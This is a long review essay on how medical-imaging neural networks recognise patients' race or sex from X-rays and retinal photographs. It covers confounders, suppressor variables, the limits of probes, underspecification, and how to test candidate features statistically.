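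Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but mostly unspoken belief among radiologists that reading race from an image is almost impossible. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, radiologists do no better than guessing. But radiologists aren't trained for this task. Weiss and colleagues trained two radiologists to predict death, and the two did about as well as a network. With similar feedback, radiologists might learn to recognise race too.

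### Explanations based on the body

The obvious candidates are bodily traits that differ on average between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues tested some by predicting race from the recorded trait alone, and others by altering the X-rays and training a new network on them.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | At most 0.61 |
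| Disease | Only films with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Disease | Network trained on data with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Films with the brightest areas flattened | 0.96 in Boston, 0.95 at Stanford |
| Several at once | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.65 |

Body mass index isn't the main explanation. When Gichoya and colleagues grouped patients by body mass index, the networks still recognised race with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99.

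The results on disease are harder to reconcile. The drop to 0.75 suggests that the network had been using differences in disease, but networks did just as well on films without any abnormal finding as on the whole collection. Gichoya and colleagues list the 0.75 in a table but don't discuss it. The score may have dropped because equalising the diseases usually means discarding many films, which leaves the network fewer to learn from. Neither test rules out general health as a cue, because a film without a finding can still come from someone in poor health.

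They also considered the gradual effects of discrimination and hardship. If these leave traces in the body, the traces should build up over the years and make older patients easier to classify. But the networks did about equally well at all ages.

To test whether the networks relied on bone density, Gichoya and colleagues capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which turns the densest bone a uniform grey. This hardly affected the AUC. However, they had no way to check how much bone remained visible, and a rib can still have a clear outline when its brightest parts have turned grey.

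### Blurring, cropping and heatmaps

Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the X-rays to find out where the information about race was. An image can be broken down into broad waves of light and dark, which form the large shapes, and narrow ones, which form the fine texture. Keeping only the broad waves blurs the image, but the AUC stayed high until the blurring was severe. With only the narrow waves, networks still recognised race in images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays.

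Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95. It fell at smaller sizes, but even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance.

Next they divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square made almost no difference. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also gave a network only one square. The AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for each square in the top row, but 0.60 for the middle square of the bottom row.

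Several of the larger drops came when the researchers altered the films without retraining the network. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In the earlier version, showing only the lungs reduced the AUC for Black patients from 0.94 to 0.74, while showing everything except the lungs reduced it to 0.85. Some of these drops may have occurred only because the network had not been trained on films altered in these ways.

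Heatmaps did not help either. Radiologists who examined the Grad-CAM maps found no part of the body that consistently stood out. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or above.

### What a failed search can show

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any specific feature responsible for the predictions. A few simple cues could produce the same results if each film contained several of them, so the networks aren't necessarily using something too subtle for people to describe.

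Suppose a network uses nine independent cues. Each follows a bell curve in both groups, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. If d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A single cue has d = 1 and an AUC of 0.76. Combining k such cues gives d = √k, so all nine give d = 3 and an AUC of 0.98. Removing one lowers d to √8, or 2.83, but the AUC still rounds to 0.98. A researcher who removed each cue in turn, leaving the other eight in place, would therefore conclude that each one hardly mattered.

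A single simple cue could survive most of these tests if it affected the whole film. For example, if some patients' films had slightly stronger contrast, the difference would appear in every square and in both the broad shapes and the fine texture. So finding the information everywhere in the image doesn't show that it is complicated.

In the tests without images, age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUC of 0.65, which is good evidence that these facts are not the main explanation. But the tests could not cover facts that nobody recorded, and body mass index is a crude measure of body shape. Gichoya and colleagues allow that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

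### Three changes found with StylEx

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx, which alters one visual property at a time, to a network that separated Black patients from others in the Boston films with an AUC of 0.96. They reported three changes that affected the network's score, but their panel was unsure what each one meant.

More conspicuous bones raised the score for Black patients. This could reflect denser bones, and earlier studies had found average differences in bone density between racial groups. But the panel would not conclude that the cause was biological, because nutrition and environment could also be responsible and the data included neither. The result seems to conflict with the earlier test, in which flattening the bright areas made little difference. Both results could hold if the networks had other cues when the bones were less visible.

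Larger upper lungs lowered the score. Enlarged lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term disease of the airways. Some studies have found this disease less often in Black patients, but others have found that doctors screen them for it less often. The panel thought the change was probably a confounder.

Collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs also lowered the score. They tend to look higher on films taken from the front with a portable machine. In this collection, 75.9% of White patients' films were taken from the front, compared with 68.9% of Black patients'. The panel had expected more of these films among Black patients, who are admitted to hospital more often, and so had expected higher collarbones to raise the score.

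These percentages weaken an argument by Gichoya and colleagues, who had assumed that procedures in Boston were the same regardless of race. But the difference could explain only a little, because using only the direction of the X-ray to tell Black patients' films from White patients' would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.759 − 0.689)/2, or about 0.54.

Lang and colleagues selected the three changes because each one, when made very large, noticeably altered the network's score in roughly a tenth of the images from each group, or a fifth from one group. This shows that the changes can influence the network, but not how much of its AUC of 0.96 depends on them.

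### Shades of grey and the settings of the machine

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tried removing all the anatomy by counting the pixels of each shade of grey in each film and discarding their positions. Using nearly 300,000 films, they trained a program to predict from these counts whether a patient was Black. It reached an AUC of 0.77, about as good as one of the nine cues in the example above.

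The shades could reflect many things, including body build, since a larger body blocks more of the X-rays. Burns and colleagues also trained networks on whole films from a single model of machine, and these networks reached an AUC of 0.99 even when the voltage was the same and the exposure varied only within a narrow range. So differences in those settings can't be the main explanation, at least for that machine. The shades alone also contain much less information than the whole film.

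Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe an article by Lotter (2024) in *Nature Communications* as finding that technical factors in how films are taken, such as the view, are major contributors to race recognition. The view alone could not contribute much in Boston, where it predicts race with an AUC of only 0.54. If technical factors explain much of the recognition there, several would have to work together, or the view would have to change how other cues appear.

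Sutariya and Petersen tested whether cropping would help. They trained networks to diagnose disease from the Boston films, then kept the internal features fixed and trained only a final step to predict race. The AUC for race was 0.64 in Boston and 0.62 at Stanford. Banerjee and colleagues had reported AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86 with a similar procedure. Sutariya and Petersen left out side views, used one film per patient and balanced the diseases across racial groups in the Boston test films. Any of these choices could have lowered the AUC.

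Cropping the films to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race at Stanford from 0.623 to 0.593, removing about a quarter of the advantage over guessing (0.5). Blacking out everything outside the lungs except a margin around them reduced it to 0.566, removing nearly half of that advantage. Neither change made much difference in Boston. These networks learned to diagnose disease, so the results may not apply to a network trained specifically to recognise race.

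*RadDiff* (2026) introduces a program that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. The paper compares X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled as White with others it confidently labelled as Asian, and attributes the classifier's success largely to non-biological confounders. The comparison is useful evidence that such confounders are present, but weaker evidence that they account for most of the classifier's success, because a difference between two sets of X-rays doesn't show how much the classifier relies on it.

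### Reading a social category as biology

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They note that genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. Their networks learned to predict the race patients reported, using anything on the film that correlated with it. That could include the effects of nutrition, pollution, work, medical care or the hospital's equipment.

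Readers could easily mistake one of these correlations for a biological difference. For example, someone who saw only the StylEx result for the upper lungs might report that Black people naturally have smaller lungs. The panel knew of no racial differences in lung volume and noted that such variation tends to follow social and environmental factors. It asked whether the association would remain if the groups had similar incomes, smoking habits and rates of referral to hospital, but the study could not answer this.

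Some of the differences may well be physical. Poor nutrition can weaken bones and polluted air can damage lungs, and an X-ray may show the effects accurately. But this wouldn't mean that people were born with these differences, or that the differences define a racial group.

External validation does little to prevent this mistake, because all of Gichoya and colleagues' datasets came from the United States, where differences in care and living conditions may affect Black patients in Atlanta and Boston alike. Tests in countries with different social conditions would be more informative, although the racial categories might not mean the same thing there.

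### What the researchers thought mattered

Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network trained for another purpose could learn to recognise race without anyone noticing. The ability to predict race, they write, "is itself not the issue of importance". If the network made more mistakes for one racial group, a radiologist checking its work might miss the pattern, because radiologists can't see patients' race on the films. The FDA had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

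The result also creates a privacy problem, which the National Cancer Institute workshop discussed. Hospitals remove names and other personal details before sharing images, but a network may still be able to identify the patient's race.

One proposed remedy is to remove information about race from the images. Gichoya and colleagues thought this might be impossible, since the networks continued to recognise race after every reasonable alteration they tried. Sutariya and Petersen's results are slightly more encouraging, because cropping weakened the prediction of race at Stanford while the AUC for diagnosis fell only from 0.742 to 0.738. Instead of removing the information, Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers check how well their models work for patients of different races, sexes and ages. This requires datasets to include self-reported race, but developers don't need to know which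 cue the network uses.

The study's evidence does not support its claim that AI models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes. The study did not establish any new disparities, and a network can contain information about race without using it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite later work suggesting that networks trained to detect a single disease relied on race only slightly, if at all.

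## If a network uses a feature, is the feature linked to the disease?

Nobody has yet worked out which features networks use to recognise race. But even a complete and accurate list of the features a network uses would not show which are related to the label. A network can rely on a confounder that is correlated with the disease, such as the type of X-ray machine. It can also rely on a feature that is uncorrelated with the disease, because that feature makes another one more informative.

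### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose a program takes two brightness readings from each chest X-ray. Reading A comes from the lungs, which look brighter when they contain fluid or when the exposure is low. Reading B comes from a corner of the film outside the body, where brightness depends only on the exposure. Let S be the disease signal and N the noise from the exposure, so that A = S + N and B = N, where S and N are independent and each has a variance of 1.

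The best formula is A − B, which equals S exactly. Its weights for A and B, 1 and −1, are equal in size, but B's correlation with the disease signal is 0. A doctor who looked only at the corners of films would learn nothing about who was ill. B still improves the formula, because A alone has a correlation of only 0.71 with S. Statisticians call a feature like B a suppressor.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem for recordings of brain activity in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One sensor might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. In another example, the best classifier gives a sensor with no information about the task twice as much weight as the sensor that has it. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

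Their correction is to multiply the weights by the data's covariance matrix, which lists how much each reading varies and how much each pair of readings varies together. Here A has a variance of 2 (1 from S and 1 from N), B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because both contain N.

| Reading | Weight | Calculation | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) | 1 |
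| B | −1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) | 0 |

The corrected values, (1, 0), show that the disease signal appears in A and not in B. The weights only specify how to extract that signal from the readings. Each corrected value is the covariance between a reading and the program's output, divided by the output's variance if that isn't 1. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected values follow the same pattern as each reading's covariance with the label, which can be measured without a model. Researchers still use the correction in brain imaging, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

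The correction does not remove confounders, because they are correlated with the disease. It is also exact only for linear models, and most image networks are far from linear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models.

### Why explanation methods highlight suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out how various explainable AI (XAI) methods treat two features like these. When the noise in the two features is correlated, most of the methods give the suppressor some importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) lists plain gradients, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods with this problem. Plain gradients have it because the gradient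 of A − B is 1 for A and −1 for B.

Covering the corner of the film would not reveal the mistake, because the program does get worse without B. Haufe and colleagues point out that a common way to check an explanation is to remove the highlighted feature and see whether performance drops, and a suppressor passes this check. Using a simpler model doesn't solve the problem either, since A − B has only two terms and is still easy to misread.

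Editing the image can give either answer, depending on what the edit changes. Brightening only the corner lowers the score, which suggests the corner matters. But a real change in exposure would brighten the lungs and the corner together, leaving A − B unchanged. A generator that had learned how exposure affects a whole film might therefore correctly show that exposure makes no difference to the score.

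It is unclear whether this program "uses" exposure, since it needs to measure exposure only to keep exposure from affecting its output. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for that age. If an explanation ranks age as important, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in older people.

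*Feature salience* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a watermark on an image. The watermark could be a shortcut that predicts the label, or a suppressor that helps the model remove unwanted variation. Methods that assign importance to parts of the image can't distinguish the two, but testing on other data may help. If every film at another hospital had the same exposure, A − B would work just as well there, whereas a network that depended on a shortcut would usually do worse where the shortcut was missing.

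How often this matters in practice is uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but says the effect on real applications is hard to estimate and probably varies a lot between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the data in question. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes earlier tests on images in which the correct answer was a simple block shape placed on a background. Explanation methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and sometimes an edge detector that ignored the model did better.

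### What would make an explanation correct?

Haufe and colleagues blame these failures on how researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers invent an algorithm, call its output "importance" and show a few convincing examples, without defining a correct answer. Haufe and colleagues want them to start with what the user needs to know, define it formally, and only then design a method. Researchers would then check the method mathematically and on artificial data where the right answer is known, such as brain scans with lesions drawn in.

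They propose a minimum requirement for explanations that people use to make discoveries. If a method marks a feature as important, the feature should be statistically associated with the label. This requirement rules out B in the example above. It does not rule out confounders or show what causes the disease, so they call it necessary but not sufficient.

They also argue that an expert's approval is not enough. An expert may accept a wrong explanation because it looks plausible, or reject a correct one because it involves a pattern nobody has described. The second mistake is especially serious for anyone hoping to learn something new from a network.

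However, the requirement may be too strict for some discoveries. Suppose a disease occurs in everyone who has exactly one of two signs, and in no one who has both or neither. If half of all people have each sign, independently of the other, then each sign is equally common in the sick and the well. Neither sign alone is associated with the disease, but together they predict it perfectly. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses a similar case to show what is lost by scoring features one at a time. Most signs that radiologists use probably carry some information by themselves, but networks can learn combinations that doctors would not think to check.

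B also becomes informative when combined with A. Among films with the same reading for A, those with a lower B must have a higher S. *cc-Shapley* therefore treats suppression as a form of collider bias, an association that appears between two unrelated things when something they both affect is held fixed. Here the disease and the exposure both affect A. To distinguish B from a sign that really matters only in combination, a researcher has to know how the readings came about, and can't learn this from the trained network.

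### Information that a network contains but does not use

A second kind of mistake arises when researchers look inside a network. To find out whether its internal features contain some piece of information, they often keep the network's weights fixed and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict that information from the network's activity. Sutariya and Petersen used a probe to test for race.

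If the probe succeeds, a simple model can extract the information from the network's features, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated internal features, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance, and computes its disease score as x₁ + x₂. A probe might find that x₁ − x₂ predicts sex perfectly. The disease score and the probe's prediction use the same two features, but they are uncorrelated because their covariance is the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂, which is 0.

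Gichoya and colleagues used a probe to argue that networks trained to detect disease might also rely on race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Ben Glocker and colleagues at Imperial College London tested how strongly a probe result supports this claim. They probed four networks for race using the same Stanford films.

| Network | AUC for Asian patients | AUC for Black patients | AUC for White patients |
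|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Not trained, with random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to look for race in them. Yet the probe did about as well on it as on the networks trained to detect disease. The probe beat guessing even on a network with random weights, because those weights preserved enough of the image. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned, unless it does clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network or one trained for a different task.

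Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the network trained only on disease, but its AUC for race was on average about 0.17 higher than the probe's. The disease-only network had evidently not learned to pick out race nearly as well as it could have. When they plotted the main directions in which that network's internal features varied, they saw no obvious grouping by race or sex. Some statistical tests found links between race and the disease scores, so they could not rule out a small influence. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the network used race.

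A more direct approach is to remove the information and measure the effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 characteristics of patients at a Boston hospital, using 230,697 chest X-rays. They took the internal features of six general-purpose networks and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a characteristic such as the patient's sex. Then they trained a new simple classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUC for ten common findings fell.

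| Characteristic | Probe's AUC | Average fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the networks, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure had the largest effect, although it was harder to detect with the probe. The strength of the association between the characteristic and the finding among patients was the best predictor of the fall, explaining about half of the variation. Adding how well the probe could detect the characteristic explained less than one percentage point more.

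Kim and colleagues removed only the information that a linear formula could find. A small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more complex classifier might have used what was left. When they tried a nonlinear method of removal on five characteristics, the ranking stayed the same. Subtracting a characteristic also removes part of anything correlated with it. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the falls from removing each separately. Some of the fall attributed to heart failure could therefore equally be attributed to atrial fibrillation or age.

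The same caution applies to a search for new signs. If a probe could recover heart width from Lu and colleagues' network, the reason might only be that heart width is easy to recover from any reasonable summary of a chest X-ray. The result would not show that the network uses heart width to predict death.

### Equally accurate networks can rely on different cues

Researchers usually could have trained many other networks that score just as well as the one they are studying. Suppose that in the training data, a wide heart and fluid around the lungs always occur together and predict some outcome. Let H and F be measurements of the two, scaled so that H = F on every X-ray. A network could then use H, F or any mix wH + (1 − w)F, and its scores would be the same. Testing on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal which version the network had learned. At a hospital where doctors drained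 the fluid early, the versions would give different answers.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that perform about equally well on held-out data. The usual explanation of shortcuts is that a misleading cue improves the test score, so every well-trained network should learn it. But an underspecified procedure can produce networks with different weaknesses on different runs, and which one the researcher gets depends on chance.

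To test this on medical images, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random numbers that set some of their weights before the last stage of training. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The researchers calculated that chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time, although they had only 287 photographs from the new camera. For two of the networks, the match between predicted and actual risk was almost identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the new one.

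They also trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy on four skin types. The evidence here is weaker. Accuracy varied more than expected for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising. They describe it as exploratory.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, did a much larger experiment. For each combination of five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, and four network designs, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the final layer. By their main test, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group of 50. But the copies often disagreed about individual patients. They disagreed about only 1.2% of images in one group trained on blood cells, but about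 50% in one trained on breast ultrasound.

Calling some of these networks "indistinguishable" probably overstates how similar their accuracy is. The breast ultrasound test had only 156 images, so even large differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and a test that compared the networks' answers image by image found more differences. But all the copies in a group started from the same weights except in the final layer, and networks with more varied starting points might have disagreed more.

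### Comparing the explanations

These experiments show that equally accurate networks can behave differently, but they don't show which cues the networks use. Two networks may also give the same answers for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Researchers usually look for this by comparing heatmaps, as Arun and colleagues did with two pneumothorax networks.

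*Agree to Disagree* (2021) used a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from Boston to retrain a common type of network while changing the random seed, the order of the films or the share of internal features that training randomly switched off. It then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation alone which of two networks it described. If the classifier can do this easily, the networks' explanations differ systematically and not just from one film to the next. According to the paper's full title, models with identical designs can "produce distinct explanations".

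Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between heatmaps and areas marked by experts varied substantially across five training runs on Stanford X-rays. But accuracy also varied, so the overlap may have differed because some of the networks were worse. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks that detect glaucoma. For two of the network designs, the typical correlation between heatmaps was between 0 and 0.25. Those networks were trained on different parts of the data, which could explain some of the disagreement.

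Explanations may differ because the model was retrained or because the explanation method is unstable. SHAP, for example, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, partly by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources of disagreement by retraining the model with the explanation method fixed, and then rerunning the method on a single trained model. Retraining usually made more difference on small tables of data, but rerunning the explanation made more difference on two larger ones. It therefore makes sense to check how much heatmaps vary for a single X-ray network before comparing heatmaps from retrained networks.

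### What agreement would show

A feature that mattered in 50 separately trained networks would be unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all 50 networks would have learned from the same films, and if pneumonia was more common in films from portable machines, they could all have learned that association.

Lockfisch and colleagues combined several chest X-ray networks and accepted only unanimous answers. This made the results more stable, but for some films the networks still all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the networks share biases. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 24 characteristics had almost the same order of importance in all six networks, with rank correlations above 0.96, although some of the networks had learned only from everyday photographs. The simplest explanation is that the ranking reflects which conditions occur together and show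 up on films at that hospital, rather than anything peculiar to one network.

Agreement between models also doesn't rule out suppressors. In the exposure example, A − B is the only linear formula that recovers the disease signal perfectly, so every well-trained linear model would give B a weight of −1. Testing on data from many hospitals would help with the portable machines if their link with pneumonia varied between hospitals, but it would not help with B, because B would still be useful wherever exposure varied.

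Disagreement between networks is also easy to overinterpret. In the example of the heart and the fluid, one network might rely only on H and another only on F. Their heatmaps would highlight different places, even though both measurements are real signs of the disease.

### Real signs that a network ignores

A network that relies only on F gives heart width a weight of 0, so someone inspecting the network might wrongly conclude that heart width is unrelated to the disease. Haufe and colleagues warned about both this error and the opposite one. The surgeon in their example could miss the right tissue because the classifier gave little weight to a sensor that picked up the signal.

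The covariance correction works here too. If H and F are equal and have a variance of 1, every entry in their covariance matrix is 1. Multiplying the matrix by the weights (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which correctly shows that both are associated with the disease. But the correction requires measurements of heart width, so it couldn't be used for a sign nobody has thought of.

One of the two cues can go unused even if they are not equally good. A chest drain is much easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Once a network has learned to detect drains, its errors on films with drains are already small, so training adjusts the weights less towards detecting the lung edge. If doctors did not already know about the lung edge, they would not discover it by inspecting this network.

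Researchers can sometimes get a network to use a cue it hadn't used before by removing the dominant cue and retraining, as Hill's team found with knee X-rays. Those cues were probably all confounders, but the same method could reveal a real sign of disease. For pneumothorax, this would mean training only on X-rays taken before doctors inserted a drain.

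## How is a candidate feature tested, and can people be taught to see it?

Inspecting a network can only suggest that a feature is linked to a disease. To test the link, researchers must measure the feature in people whose data were not used to find it. One unusually complete example of such testing comes from recognising a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task with no medical use. Sex makes a good test case because hospitals record it for nearly everyone, men and women are about equally common in most collections, and eye doctors did not know that these photographs showed it.

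### Was the original result real?

Poplin and colleagues at Google had reported an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from retinal photographs. In a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had replicated this result and that the Google team had not shared its network. The published heatmaps highlighted only the optic disc and the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Eye doctors had been guessing at what the network used, and one guess was traces of mascara.

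Networks can recognise sex from retinal photographs, but how well they do it depends a lot on whose eyes are photographed. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 with photographs from the same study in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Poplin and colleagues had also used UK Biobank, so other populations were a harder test. The accuracy of Korot and colleagues' network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.80 in a varied group of clinic patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

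In the London photographs, the network was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. It may therefore rely on the fovea, although diseased eyes could be harder for other reasons. It was also right for 77.0% of 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read, so at least part of the cue it uses must survive in a bad photograph. That part might be colour or the course of the large vessels.

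### From pictures to 14 predictions

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues searched for the cue in four phases, which they call development, inspiration, exploration and verification.

In the development phase, the researchers used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes to train, tune and test a network that predicts sex. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not use diseases more common in one sex. They also mirrored the right eyes to look like left ones, which removed a large difference unrelated to sex. The AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

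Delavari and colleagues made heatmaps and altered images to get ideas for features to test. The heatmaps combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, the method whose maps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network. They mostly highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels. The altered images were more specific. When the team changed a photograph to raise its "male" score, thick tubes resembling vessels appeared and the edge of the disc grew sharper. When they raised the "female" score, the disc faded. They concluded that the vessels and the disc might be more prominent in men, and made 14 measurable predictions from this, such as that men's vessels should have more branches and that the area around the disc should be darker in men.

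It is hard to tell how much the pictures helped. Delavari and colleagues could have made the same kinds of picture from the network trained on shuffled labels and used them to make predictions. If just as many of those predictions had held up, the original pictures would have done little more than prompt people to measure vessels and discs.

### Testing the predictions on new photographs

The men and women in any set of photographs will differ in some ways by chance. A network can learn one of these differences and the altered images can show it, so measuring the same photographs again would seem to confirm that the difference is real. In *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, a review mostly about molecular data, Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn that machine learning often finds patterns that hold in one group of patients but not in the wider population.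 New photographs are a better test because they rarely have the same chance differences as the original set.

In the exploration phase, Delavari and colleagues measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. They marked the disc and fovea under an ophthalmologist's supervision and traced the vessels with separate software, so the measurements did not depend on the network that recognised sex. For each feature they calculated a P-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one they measured if men and women do not really differ. Researchers usually call a difference significant if P is below 0.05. But if they test 14 unrelated features and none really differs, the chance of at least one P-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

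They therefore used this phase only as a filter. They report that nine predictions passed, and in the verification phase they tested nine features on another 400 photographs. (Their results actually show ten P-values below 0.05. They did not retest vessel coverage in the macula, the area around the fovea, which had a P-value of 0.028.)

Running nine tests still raises the chance of a false finding. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by nine and accept only P-values below 0.0056. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also misses many real differences. Delavari and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to limit the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%.

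1. Sort the m P-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the P-value at rank k a limit of 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the lowest place in the list where the P-value is within its limit. Accept that finding and all those above it.

The table shows how this works for the nine features. Differences are in standard deviations, and the uncorrected P-values are calculated from the corrected ones that Delavari and colleagues published.

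| Feature, with the predicted direction | Difference in 100 photographs | Difference in 400 photographs | P-value in the 400 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More junctions and endpoints in men's vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.0056 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.0035 | 0.0111 |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.0078 | 0.0167 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0200 | 0.0222 |
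| More vessel coverage in men, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.0269 | 0.0278 |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.118 | 0.0333 |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | Above 0.3 | 0.0389 |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | Above 0.3 | 0.0444 |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | Above 0.3 | 0.0500 |

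Five features passed. Dividing 0.05 by nine would have left only the top two.

Total length and coverage of the upper quarter only just passed. The P-values match one-sided tests, which are reasonable because every prediction had a direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and those two features would fail. They would also fail if the macula had been a tenth test, unless it had differed too. The 500 test photographs came from only 367 people, and treating two eyes of one person as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is. Junctions, branches and total length also describe nearly the same thing. The study is therefore best read as supporting two findings: more branching vessels in men, and a darker area around the disc.

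Every difference shrank on retesting. Some shrinkage is normal, because with 100 photographs a difference has to exceed about a third of a standard deviation to be significant, and a smaller real difference reaches that threshold only if chance exaggerates it. But chance would rarely produce a fall as large as the one for branches, from 1.07 to 0.27, which suggests that the two sets of photographs differed in some other way.

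### Do other studies find the same features?

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) had approached the question without a network, in a paper that Dieck and colleagues answered with a letter of the same title. In 112 young Japanese adults, they took measurements that eye doctors already knew about and combined the most useful ones in a formula, which reached an AUC of 0.78. In women, the area around the disc was greener and bluer, the disc was more oval, and the upper artery on the temple side ran closer to the macula.

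Delavari and colleagues criticised this work for testing about 40 measurements without correcting for multiple tests. When the Benjamini-Hochberg method is applied to the 39 published P-values, 21 of the 25 that were below 0.05 remain significant. These include the colours and the position of the artery, but not the oval disc. A feature that fails the correction may still be real, however. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) later found that women's discs were also more oval in 1,653 healthy eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima.

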